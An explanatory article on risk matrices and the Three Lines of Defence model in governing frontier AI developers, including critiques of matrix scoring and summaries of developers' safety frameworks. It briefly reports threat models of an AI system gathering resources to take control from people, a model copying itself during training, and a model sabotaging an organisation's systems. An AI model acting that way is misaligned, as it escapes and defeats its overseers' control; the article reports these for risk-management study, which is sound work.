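# Risk matrices and the Three Lines of Defence in the governance of frontier AI developers

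## What the two tools do and why they are used together

A risk matrix is a grid that rates a risk by how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The Three Lines of Defence model, now more often called the Three Lines model, divides an organisation's work on risk among three groups. The people who run an activity manage its risks (the first line), specialists support and challenge them (the second), and internal auditors who report to the board check the work of both (the third). The matrix grew out of military safety engineering, and the Three Lines model spread through banking with the encouragement of bank supervisors. Researchers have since proposed both for the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

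Those companies are frontier AI developers, which train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the best known. Their models are general-purpose, so the same one can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most standards for managing AI risk predate such systems and deal with AI built for narrow tasks. Unlike an engineer assessing a lift, a developer releasing a general-purpose model knows only some of what people will try to do with it.

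### The harms in question

One fear is that a model will help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) describes terrorists who use AI systems to obtain or create toxins and pathogens. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at least as well as people across a wide range of mental tasks.) The model could supply expertise that the terrorists lack.

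Cyberattacks follow a similar pattern. In an example from Ziosi and colleagues, a gang with moderate resources attacks small businesses with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The gang uses AI to harvest email addresses, write the malicious code and compose convincing messages. This reduces the skill and time each step takes, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often. The result is a crime wave, but the same steps aimed at a power grid could cause a catastrophe.

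An AI system's own actions can also cause harm that nobody intended, because AI systems do not always do what their developers or operators want. Koessler and Schuett worry about a highly capable system that gathers resources until it can take control from people. They also work through a smaller example, in which a model copies itself during or just after training and the staff cannot be sure that they have found every copy. Commercial competition makes all of these dangers worse because it gives companies a reason to skimp on safety.

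Authors set different thresholds for calling a harm catastrophic. Koessler and Schuett use the word loosely for widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. But they also cite Khlaaf's 2023 risk matrix for AI, in which the "catastrophic" level begins at a single death or permanent total disability, and they suggest adding a higher level, "global", above it.

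### The vocabulary, with a house by a river

The international vocabulary of risk management, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), defines risk very broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". This covers good surprises as well as bad ones, and lawsuits against a company as well as pandemics. Safety engineers define risk more narrowly, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the narrower definition for frontier AI because the main concern is injury to people rather than a company's missed targets.

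For a house beside a river, the likelihood of a flood is the chance that water comes in, say one in twenty in any year, and the consequence is the resulting damage, say £30,000 of repairs. The international definition allows a likelihood to be a number or a word such as "unlikely", and to be based on measurement or judgement. An assessor can therefore rate a risk without any data, but this makes it hard for a reader to tell a measurement from a guess. A likelihood also needs a stated period. A one-in-twenty chance each year becomes about a 72% chance of at least one flood over a 25-year mortgage, if each year is independent of the last.

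The house's inherent risk, meaning its risk before any safeguards, is an average of £1,500 of damage a year. The owner then buys a flood barrier. The barrier is a control, meaning a measure that changes a risk. If it holds back nine floods in ten, water comes in about one year in 200 and the average loss falls to £150 a year. This is the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the barrier in place. Bankers call inherent risk "gross" and residual risk "net".

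The second figure depends on the "nine in ten", which is itself an estimate. The Bureau of Indian Standards warns alongside its definitions that controls do not always have the effect people assume, and that residual risk can include risks nobody has identified. In this example, the barrier may be in the garage when the river rises, or the water may come up through the drains. Both warnings also apply to much larger risks.

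Risk tolerance is the level of risk that an organisation, or a householder, has decided in advance to accept. If the owner settled on an average loss of £500 a year before buying anything, the expected loss is above that limit without the barrier and within it with the barrier. Setting the limit first matters because someone who has already seen the estimate can always choose a limit that it meets. *Corporate governance* (2026), published by the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, includes the words "decided in advance" in its definition of a related term, risk appetite.

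Assurance is an evidence-backed statement about whether risk management and its controls work. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body behind the current version of the Three Lines model, counts managers' own statements as assurance but says those of internal auditors deserve more confidence because the auditors are independent of management.

Calibration is harder to establish than anything above. Probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that events given a 1% chance happen about once in a hundred cases. An insurer that covers 10,000 houses like this one, on many different rivers, should see about 50 floods a year if "one in 200" is right. If it sees 500, the estimate was ten times too low. Banks also compare their estimates with outcomes, which is called backtesting, and the Basel Committee expects them to do it regularly. The owner of a single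 house cannot check an estimate this way, because 50 years in a row without a flood are likely whether the true annual chance is one in 200 (78%) or one in 100 (61%).

### Where the matrix came from

A risk matrix has bands of likelihood along one side and bands of consequence along the other, and each cell has a rating for that combination. The format developed in American military safety standards, as McAllister and Turner describe in *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*. The 1969 standard defined levels of hazard, from negligible to catastrophic, and the 1977 version added levels of probability, described in words. The two were combined in a grid in 1984. In 1993 the probability levels were given numbers, with "frequent" defined as more than one in ten and "improbable" as less than one in a million.

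McAllister, of the US Air Force, and Turner, of the arms manufacturer Raytheon, acknowledge that a committee chose these numbers. The scale had too few levels for each to be a tenth of the one above, so the "remote" band runs from one in a thousand to one in a million. The figure of one in a million came from munitions work, where it had seemed unattainably low. The 1993 version also didn't specify whether the numbers applied to a single item or to a whole fleet. If each of a thousand aircraft has a probability of one in a million, the probability for the fleet is about one in a thousand, which is at the other end of "remote". The 2000 version applied the numbers to a single item.

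Reactor engineers were working with the same two quantities. In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer plotted the probability of accidents against the radioactive iodine they would release, and drew a curve marking the limit of acceptable risk. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), Farmer made the curve stricter for the largest accidents because he believed the public minds one great disaster more than many small ones. A matrix is cruder than a curve, but its designers must also decide how much extra weight to give the worst outcomes.

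### Where the three lines came from

The origins of the Three Lines model are less clear. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) reports theories that trace it to the military, sport and quality control. The Basel Committee suggested something similar for banks in 1999, and the first explicit mention was probably in 2003, either in a report by the UK's Financial Services Authority or in a paper by Roman Kräussl. The financial crisis of 2007–2008, to which risk management failures had contributed, made the model popular. Supervisors began to recommend it, and the Institute of Internal Auditors published its own version in 2013. In 2020 the institute revised the text and dropped "of Defense" from the name, partly to stress that managing risk also helps an organisation achieve its aims.

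In a bank, the first line is the business unit that takes the risk, such as the lending desk. The second includes the risk management and compliance departments, and the third is internal audit. The model has spread well beyond banks. The UK government recommends it to its departments in *The Orange Book Management of Risk*. Under this guidance, the board decides how much risk the organisation is willing to take and makes sure that everyone's role in managing it is clear.

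### How a rating depends on people

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, users of a risk matrix must already have a list of hazards and estimates of how likely and how severe each accident would be. The Three Lines model is used alongside the matrix because whoever produces those estimates may have an interest in the answer.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and the team behind it rates the risk that it will help someone make a pathogen as "remote" in likelihood and "catastrophic" in consequence. In Schuett's scheme for AI companies, the managers in charge of the work are the first line. They make the estimate and report it to the board, typically as a heat map (another name for a risk matrix). The second line can ask why the likelihood is "remote" and not "occasional", and which tests support that rating. If it follows the Basel Committee's guidance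 for banks, it also tells the board what the estimate assumes and where it may be weak. The board compares the result with the company's risk tolerance. Internal audit examines the method: where the data came from, whether they are reliable, and who approved the calculation.

The Basel Committee's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026) states that the head of internal audit should inform the board if senior managers and the risk department disagree significantly about how much risk the bank faces and the department has not told the board. This rule matters for any company that reports risk by matrix, because a board that sees only the final cell cannot tell whether the rating was agreed or a disagreement was concealed.

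Neither tool makes up for a failure of the other. A company may have three well-staffed lines and a complete file of approvals but still act on a risk estimate that somebody made up, and its auditors might find nothing wrong with the procedure. Another company may produce a careful estimate for managers who have already fixed the launch date. Koessler and Schuett warn of this second failure, noting that it may be easier and cheaper to adopt risk assessment techniques than to follow through on their results.

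A dispute in American nuclear regulation around 1970 had elements of both. It concerned the chance that a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail when a routine fault required it. General Electric, which sold reactors, put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Wellock recounts that Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, called the estimate "nonsense" and told superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". The commission's staff put the unreliability of shutdown systems at about one in a thousand, some 400 billion times higher. One consultant who reached a figure similar to the staff's had allowed for common-cause failures, in which a single fire or manufacturing defect disables several safeguards at once. Such a defect had already disabled shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

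People who were not selling reactors were thus able to expose an absurd rating, which is the purpose of a second line, but they could not replace it with a proven one. The staff set an informal goal of one in ten million for any single accident scenario of this kind. Wellock notes that confirming a reactor met this goal would have taken generations of operating experience. The dispute over the shutdown failures remained unresolved for another 15 years.

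Frontier AI developers have less data to work with than reactor engineers, who could collect failure rates for valves and pumps. Ziosi and colleagues point out that no relevant historical data exist for loss of control over an AI system. Developers have partly avoided this problem by using capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger set safeguards and stand in for a direct estimate of risk. But a test of what a model can do does not by itself measure how likely harm is. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend risk matrices to these companies, though they concede that the likelihoods entered may be highly speculative.

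When a catastrophe is rare or has never happened, a likelihood rating of "remote" on a risk matrix might reflect real information about the chance of disaster, or only the opinion of whoever chose the rating. If it is only an opinion, a company can still use the matrix to sort its concerns, but it cannot use it to show a regulator or its own board that a risk is within tolerance.

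## How a risk matrix produces a rating, and when the ranking is wrong

A company that uses a risk matrix only to rank its risks still needs the ranking to be right. A matrix can rank risks wrongly even when every probability entered is accurate, and that accuracy is doubtful for catastrophes. Some of these errors come from careless design, but others are inherent in using a grid.

### From an event to a cell

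Suppose a frontier AI developer wants to rate the risk that criminals will use its new model to attack a payments network. The assessors first need to define an event that will either happen or not within a set period, such as "an attack within a year of release, planned with the model's help, that stops card payments across a country for a day". "Misuse of the model" is too vague to have a probability.

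They then divide likelihood and consequence into bands and number them:

| Score | Chance in a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.1% | below $1m |
| 2 | 0.1–1% | $1–10m |
| 3 | 1–10% | $10–100m |
| 4 | 10–50% | $100m–1bn |
| 5 | above 50% | above $1bn |

The assessors estimate a 2% chance of the attack and a loss of $300m, which puts the risk in likelihood band 3 and loss band 4. In some matrices, each cell already has a colour or a word, which the assessors read off. In others, including this one, they multiply the two band numbers, so the rating is 3 × 4 = 12. If the board tolerates only scores below 10, the company has to act. It blocks requests that look like preparation for such an attack, the assessors lower their estimate of the likelihood to 0.5%, and the new score is 2 × 4 = 8, which is within tolerance. Rating a risk again to show that a control works is one of the common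 uses Pickering lists in *Risk matrices*.

The score depends heavily on where the bands begin and end. Safeguards that cut the chance of an attack from 9% to 1.1% remove about seven-eighths of the risk but leave the score at 12. Cutting the chance from 1.1% to 0.9% then lowers the score to 8. A manager who wants to launch therefore has good reason to argue that the chance is 0.9% rather than 1.1%.

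Car makers face the same temptation, as Krisper (2021) describes in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*. Under the ISO 26262 safety standard, engineers score a hazard for its severity, how often drivers are exposed to it and how well they can control it. The total determines how strict the development process must be. Moving a borderline hazard from the strictest level to the one below can halve the development effort, and the definitions are vague enough to allow it. For example, one exposure level covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and the next covers those that an average driver meets at least once a month, so it is unclear where a situation that arises eight times a year belongs.

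### Words, scores and quantities

A qualitative scale uses words such as "rare" and "likely". A semi-quantitative scale attaches scores to the words or to ranges, like the 1 to 5 in the payments example. A quantitative scale uses the probabilities and losses themselves.

People interpret verbal risk categories differently. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, reviewed 30 oil and gas papers that recommended matrices as best practice. In 97% of the scoring methods, at least some of the bands had no numerical definition. Among those with numbers, "frequent" meant more than once a year in one paper and more than once in ten years in another. For this reason, the New Zealand government's *Using risk scales and matrices for your organisation* tells public bodies that they must define their categories. Definitions don't fully solve the problem. Thomas and colleagues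 cite an experiment by Budescu and others in which participants gave "very likely" values as low as 43%, even though the guidelines defined it as a probability above 90%.

Some of the arithmetic people do with scores is invalid, even though scores look more exact than words. Krisper's objection is based on S. S. Stevens's classification of scales. An ordinal scale, such as places in a race, gives the order of the values but not the size of the gaps between them. On a ratio scale, such as length, weight or probability, one value can meaningfully be called twice another. Matrix scores are ordinal. In the payments example, a loss with a score of 4 is about a hundred times a loss with a score of 2, not double. When the assessors multiply 3 by 4, the resulting 12 therefore does not measure any quantity.

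Thomas and colleagues measured this distortion by dividing the percentage change in the real quantity by the percentage change in the score. In one typical drilling matrix, the middle of the loss band rises from $625,000 to $3m between scores 3 and 4. The loss increases by 380% and the score by 33%, a ratio of 11.4. The worst likelihood scale in their sample had an average ratio of 5,935.

### A national matrix for catastrophes

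The UK government uses a matrix to compare disasters. Its National Risk Register, last updated in July 2026, contains 95 risks and scenarios, including pandemics, floods, cyberattacks and war. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the likelihood bands and the names of the impact levels. The deaths and costs come from the previous edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025):

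| Score | Likelihood | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | above 25% | Catastrophic | above 1,000 | tens of billions |

*Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, in Infosecurity Magazine, quotes upper limits for "moderate" risks from the 2026 register that match those of 2025. Deaths and money are two of the measures officials use. They score each risk on seven dimensions, including essential services, security and the environment, and combine the results into one impact score.

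Both scales are logarithmic, with likelihoods and deaths rising by a factor of five from one band to the next and costs by a factor of ten. Because costs rise faster than deaths, the amount of money treated as equivalent to one death changes between bands, whether or not anyone intended it. The top of the minor band is eight deaths or a cost of £10m, which works out at £1.25m per death. At the top of the significant band, the equivalent is £10m per death.

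Officials also use different periods, estimating the chance of a flood or an accident over five years but the chance of a deliberate attack over two, because malicious threats change faster. A flood and a cyberattack both rated at 10% are therefore not equally likely. If the threat stayed constant, the cyberattack would have about a 23% chance of happening over five years.

For each risk, officials rate a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely ones. This gives everyone the same event to assess, but it leaves out the most extreme outcomes, which may account for much of the expected harm from a pandemic or a war. The pandemic in the 2026 register has a likelihood of 5–25% and assumes that up to half the population falls ill. That is more than 30 million people, so a disease that killed only one patient in a thousand would cause over 30,000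 deaths. This is about 30 times the threshold for the top band, but the impact score would be the same as for an accident that killed 1,100 people.

The government classes AI as a chronic risk, like climate change, and does not give it a separate cell in the matrix. According to the 2025 edition of the register, conventional estimates of probability and impact work less well for such enduring, systemic problems. Officials do consider how AI affects other entries in the register, for example by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

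### A ranking that is wrong by a factor of 375

The top band in the payments example also had no upper limit. Suppose the same company compares a catastrophe that would cost $500bn and has a 0.09% chance of happening in a year with a fraud that would cost $2m and has a 60% chance. The catastrophe scores 1 × 5 = 5 and the fraud scores 5 × 2 = 10, so a company that starts with the highest score will deal with the fraud first.

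Expected loss, the probability multiplied by the size of the loss, gives a very different result. The catastrophe's expected loss is $450m a year, 375 times the fraud's $1.2m. Someone who worries about great disasters more than their expected loss implies, as Farmer thought the public did about reactors, would rank the catastrophe even further ahead.

Part of the error arises because the top loss band has no upper limit. A loss of $1.1bn with a probability of 0.09% would also have a score of 5, and its expected loss would be $0.99m, slightly less than the fraud's. That score is about right for a loss of $1.1bn but far too low for one of $500bn. The rest of the error comes from multiplying the scores. The catastrophe is 250,000 times as costly as the fraud but has only two and a half times the loss score, while the fraud is 667 times as likely and has five times the likelihood score.

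Thomas and colleagues found that the top band in a typical drilling matrix, "catastrophic", began at $20m and had no upper limit. A loss on the scale of BP's Macondo blowout, which they put at $50bn, would have scored the same as one of just over $20m. This makes some sense if a company counts only its own losses, since it cannot lose more than everything it has, but not when the losses fall on other people, as they would in most AI catastrophes.

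An open-ended likelihood band can cause the same kind of mistake. Krisper repeats a fuel-leak example from *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008). One leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under the 1993 American military standard, both are "frequent". The small spill is "negligible" in severity and gets a medium rating, while the larger one is at least "marginal" and gets a high rating. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the larger leak.

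The order can also depend on whether the designer gives the worst band the highest number or the lowest. Thomas and colleagues took a published example with three possible outcomes of losing fluid while drilling a well, and scored it both ways. The expected losses in this table use the single loss figures that they assumed for each outcome:

| Outcome | Chance | Loss | Expected loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
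|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $3m | $1.2m | 20 (first) | 6 (second) |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $12.5m | $1.25m | 15 (second) | 8 (third) |
| Blowout | 5% | $50m | $2.5m | 12 (third) | 5 (first) |

When 6 is the worst score, the matrix ranks the risks in exactly the reverse order of their expected losses. Making 1 the worst score instead moves the blowout from last place to first. Of the 30 papers, 25 used higher numbers for worse bands and five used lower numbers, and Thomas and colleagues found no scientific basis for either choice.

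They then varied the width of the bands. Under the downward numbering for losses, raising the start of the top band from about $10.5m to $13.4m, and the other boundaries in proportion, moved loss of well control from first place to last, although nothing about the well had changed. They asked how an engineer could defend in court a plan based on such a ranking.

### Ten small risks and one large one

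A company usually compares each cell separately with the company's risk tolerance. Suppose assessors identify ten independent ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, each with a 0.05% chance in a year. All ten are in the lowest likelihood band of the five-band matrix. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰, or about 0.5%, which is in the next band up. If the board's limit for a catastrophe is 0.1% a year, every entry passes even though the total is about five times the limit.

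An assessor can lower the ratings, even unintentionally, by splitting a risk into smaller parts. A careful team that lists ten routes to a disaster will give each one a lower likelihood than a careless team gives its single entry for "catastrophic misuse", so the careful team's matrix will look safer.

The sum is a useful upper bound on the chance that at least one of the ten pathways happens, even if the pathways are not independent. If they always happened together or not at all, that chance would be only 0.05%. Dependence between safeguards instead makes harm more likely, because a single cause can make several of them fail at once.

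The UK government groups some of its most sensitive risks and plots each group at the average of its members' scores. This protects secrets, but the average doesn't show the chance that at least one attack in the group will happen. It can also hide the group's worst risk, since two scenarios with impact scores of 5 and 1 would appear together as a "moderate" 3.

An F/N diagram avoids these problems by adding the scenarios together. The horizontal axis is a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis is F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. Both axes are normally logarithmic. If an industry averages one accident with 10 deaths every 10 years and one with 10,000 deaths every 10,000 years, F is 0.1001 for one death. It stays at 0.1001 up to 10 deaths, then drops to 0.0001 and stays there up to 10,000. Adding up F for every whole number of deaths gives the average number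 of deaths a year, which here is two, one from each kind of accident.

A regulator can draw a limit on the diagram, as Farmer did for releases of radioactive iodine. If the permitted frequency falls tenfold each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, the limit gives one large accident the same weight as many small ones that kill the same number of people in total. A steeper line is stricter on large accidents. In a matrix, this choice is made by colouring 25 cells, which makes it harder to see.

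Krisper recommends a similar diagram for money, called a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance of losing more than any given amount. Assessors give a range for each quantity instead of choosing a band. A computer draws thousands of random combinations from those ranges and plots the results, and managers compare the curve with the loss they are willing to accept. The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Risk matrix and hazard files* (2026) is closer to an ordinary matrix, but its axes have real units. The office plots each major disaster by how often it expects one ("once in X years") and the damage in billions of francs. Readers can meaningfully multiply these two figures, unlike scores, but the matrix still shows each disaster separately.

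All of these diagrams need frequencies for large accidents as well as small ones. When nobody has those frequencies, a smooth curve can look even more authoritative than a coloured square in a risk matrix.

### Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix

Cox proposed three conditions that a risk matrix would need to meet to avoid the worst ranking errors. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), on the blog Eight to Late, goes through the proofs. Likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and the size of a risk is their product. Red cells have the highest priority and green cells the lowest.

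Weak consistency requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green one. Suppose a red cell is directly above a green one, with the boundary at a likelihood of 0.5, and both cover severities from 0.5 to 1. A risk in the red cell with a likelihood and a severity of 0.51 has a size of 0.26. A risk in the green cell with a likelihood of 0.49 and a severity of 0.99 has a size of 0.49. The green risk is larger, so red and green cells can never share an edge in a weakly consistent matrix.

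Weak consistency also rules out red cells in the bottom row and left-hand column. Those cells extend to a likelihood or severity of zero, so they contain risks smaller than some in the green corner. A consistent matrix therefore needs at least three colours.

Betweenness means that a risk whose likelihood and severity both rise gradually must pass through at least one other colour between green and red. No two-by-two matrix can meet this condition.

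Consistent colouring is based on the idea that equal risks should have equal colours. A grid can't fully achieve this because lines of equal risk are curved and cell edges are straight, so Cox applies the condition only to red and green. A cell is red if it contains risks as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in a green cell. The rule for green is the reverse. Cells that contain both large and small risks get an intermediate colour, which separates red from green and does not mean "medium risk".

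Together, the three conditions leave only one way to colour a four-by-four matrix with three colours:

| | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood 4** | green | yellow | red | red |
| **Likelihood 3** | green | yellow | red | red |
| **Likelihood 2** | green | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| **Likelihood 1** | green | green | green | green |

The bottom row is green all the way across, so an unlikely disaster gets the lowest priority however severe it is. The 1993 military standard instead rated a catastrophic hazard "high" if its probability was remote and "medium" if it was improbable. This breaks Cox's rules, but a green rating would hardly have been better, because the lowest band includes chances of both one in a thousand and one in a trillion, and no single colour suits both. Thomas and colleagues found that all 30 papers they examined broke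 at least one of the rules, usually without this justification.

Even a matrix that satisfies all three conditions can reliably rank only some pairs of risks. If likelihood and severity are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the four-by-four matrix will place one of two randomly chosen risks in red and the other in green about 22% of the time. All other pairs either share a colour or may be ranked in the wrong order. Cox concludes that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of pairs, for example less than 10%.

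The results are worse when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that more severe risks tend to be less likely. An example is a two-by-two matrix divided at 0.5 on each axis, used to rate a set of risks whose likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75. A risk with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is rated "low", and its size (likelihood times severity) is 0.14. A risk with a likelihood of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 is rated "medium", but its size is only 0.035. Every "medium" risk in this set is smaller than every "low" one, so a manager choosing between a medium and a low risk would pick the larger one more often by choosing at random than by following the matrix.

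Frequency and severity are often negatively correlated, since most organisations have frequent small accidents and rare large ones. A list of AI risks that runs from everyday fraud to mass death would probably have the same pattern. Cox's proofs show what can go wrong, but how often it does in practice depends on the risks in the list. Cox looked for research on whether matrices improve decisions and found little that was rigorous. Thomas and colleagues also looked, and found no published study that showed an improvement.

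Cox has two further objections that better colouring would not resolve. The first is that different people can give the same risk opposite ratings when its consequences are uncertain. If an accident has a 10% chance of killing 10,000 people and a 90% chance of killing nobody, one assessor may call it a disaster and another a near miss. The UK government's rule about worst cases settles such disagreements, but it leaves out the extremes. The second is that a company can't use the categories to divide up its safety budget effectively. A red risk may be very expensive to reduce, while a small sum would remove most of a yellow one, and the cell shows neither cost.

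### Which repairs work

Logarithmic bands solve the problem of arbitrary arithmetic if assessors add the scores instead of multiplying them. If each band on both axes covers a factor of ten, one extra point always stands for about ten times the risk. A risk that scores two points higher than another is then certain to be larger, as long as both are in bands with upper and lower limits. A difference of one point can still be misleading, and tied risks can't be ranked. Adding also removes the reversal that Thomas and colleagues found, because numbering the bands from the other end no longer changes the order. The UK's bands for likelihood and deaths would allow this because both go up by a factor of five, but its bands for cost would not.

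Logarithmic bands don't help with a risk that is off the end of the scale. Adding the original scores in the example gives 6 for the catastrophe and 7 for the fraud, which is still the wrong order. The company also needs more bands at the top. Two extra bands, starting at $10bn and $100bn, raise the loss score of the $500bn catastrophe from 5 to 7. Its total is then 8, which correctly ranks it above the fraud. If the company multiplied the scores instead, the catastrophe would get 7 and the fraud 10, so the order would still be wrong.

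Extra bands can also counter people's tendency to avoid the ends of a scale, and Krisper suggests adding a more extreme level for this reason. In six of the oil papers that gave enough detail, Thomas and colleagues found that 83% of likelihood scores and 52% of consequence scores were in the middle of the range. The likelihood scale also needs extending downwards. At a chance of one in a billion, the $500bn catastrophe has an expected loss of $500 a year, yet it would still be in the "below 0.1%" band. However, evidence is hardest to find for the new bands at the bottom.

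Neither change deals with the ten pathways, so the company also needs a rule that assessors combine the likelihoods of all routes to the same outcome before comparing the result with the limit. When they don't know how the routes are related, they can use the simple sum as a ceiling. The rule has to define each outcome in advance, or someone can split one outcome into several that each fall below the limit. The rule makes the comparison with the limit fair, but it doesn't fix bad scores or open bands.

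Another answer is to use the matrix only to decide which risks deserve a proper analysis. Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that matrices have many limitations but defends them, arguing that the discussion they prompt is sometimes more useful than the rating. Even Thomas and colleagues concede that any method that gets people talking about risks may be better than nothing. However, a post published by Wolters Kluwer recommends that people stop debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 and check whether the most important safeguards work.

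Screening avoids Cox's objection about budgets, because money is not allocated by colour. But a company that screens by score will discard the $500bn catastrophe without analysing it. A safer rule is to send every risk in the top consequence band for full analysis, whatever its likelihood. Krisper, and Thomas and colleagues, would replace matrices with quantitative methods, whereas Cox asks only for caution and a careful explanation of the judgements behind each rating.

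### Matrices for AI companies

Koessler and Schuett drew on other industries when they proposed that frontier AI developers use risk matrices. They began with the risk assessment techniques listed in an international standard and added others from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They kept only techniques that apply to society as well as to a business, and focused on those that can account for unlikely but very severe events. Of the ten that remained, three help identify risks, five help analyse them, and two, checklists and risk matrices, help decide whether a risk is acceptable.

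They recommend matrices because they let a company compare risks and set priorities. Yet a conventional matrix ranks risks least reliably when one of them is unlikely and very severe, which is the case they care about most. The "global" level they suggest adding at the top, above "catastrophic", would fix part of the problem, but it would not be enough if the company kept multiplying scores.

Some of their other recommendations would help with what the matrix leaves out. The Delphi technique, which collects forecasts from experts who can remain anonymous, could supply the likelihoods. In cross-impact analysis, experts judge how the likelihood of one event depends on another, which assessors need to know when they add up pathways. Koessler and Schuett advise companies to use several techniques rather than rely on any one, and they say that all ten together would be insufficient without tests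 of what a model can do and how it tends to behave.

In another version of the matrix, assessors plot consequence against vulnerability instead of likelihood. Vulnerability here means the exposure of the system at stake, such as a power grid or a country's defences against disease. A developer may find this easier to judge than the chance of an attack that has never happened. But the rating no longer contains a probability, so the board cannot compare it with a limit such as 0.1% a year.

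## How frontier developers rate catastrophic risk

The largest frontier AI developers use only part of a risk matrix for catastrophic risks. They choose a few outcomes that would all belong in the top consequence band, and for each they define a capability threshold that triggers stronger safeguards. Staff therefore compare test results with a description of a dangerous capability, and the company may never record how likely the outcome is.

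### Where likelihood enters the frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the second if it could replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to make new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The third covers models that an organisation relies on so heavily that they could sabotage its work and make a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers models that automate research, especially AI research.

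For each threshold, Anthropic describes the argument a developer should be able to make. For the first, this is a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. This argument concerns only the change in likelihood, and Anthropic does not say how large a change is significant. An increase from 0.01% to 0.02% a year doubles the risk, while an increase from 1% to 1.1% adds ten times as many percentage points. A company could reasonably decide that either increase is significant or that neither is.

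Anthropic's policy is much more exact about capabilities than about catastrophe. A model crosses the research threshold either if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI doubles the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, a year that would normally bring a ninefold improvement would bring an 81-fold one at double the pace. The policy gives no comparable figure for catastrophe and uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

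Anthropic now presents most of these arguments as recommendations to the whole industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what other developers did in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises certain safeguards, and says it will delay its most capable models in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead over its competitors.

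OpenAI was more exact about consequences in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The framework included two tests of likelihood but didn't give a probability for either. OpenAI tracked a danger only if there was a plausible route from the model to severe harm, and its safeguards had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release.

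Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the levels for weapons and cyberattacks referred to "additional expected harm" on a severe scale. Expected harm depends partly on likelihood, but the company gave no figure for the probability or the size of the harm, so an outsider could not work out what chance of disaster would put a model over the threshold.

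### Anthropic's ratings in words

Anthropic also gives each threat an overall rating, which is closer to what a matrix produces because it takes account of likelihood, severity and safeguards together. The company publishes these ratings every three to six months. The first set, in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, mainly concerned Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time:

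| Threat | Event | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power, or AI with dangerous goals causes catastrophic harm | Very low |
| Known weapons | Individuals or small groups with limited resources use a model to get chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
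| New weapons | Better-resourced groups create weapons with the potential for far more damage than COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

These are ratings of residual risk, since they allow for safeguards. They have no probability or time period attached, although Anthropic had announced that its Risk Reports would "quantify risk" across its models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, which leaves the conclusion partly to intuition.

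The February report puts a number on the severity of sabotage. Anthropic gave priority to sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. If that likelihood started at 10%, the sabotage would raise it to at least 15%. If it started at 1%, a rise to 1.5% would be enough, and the harm would be a tenth as large. Anthropic's definition doesn't give a starting likelihood, so readers can't tell which of these it has in mind.

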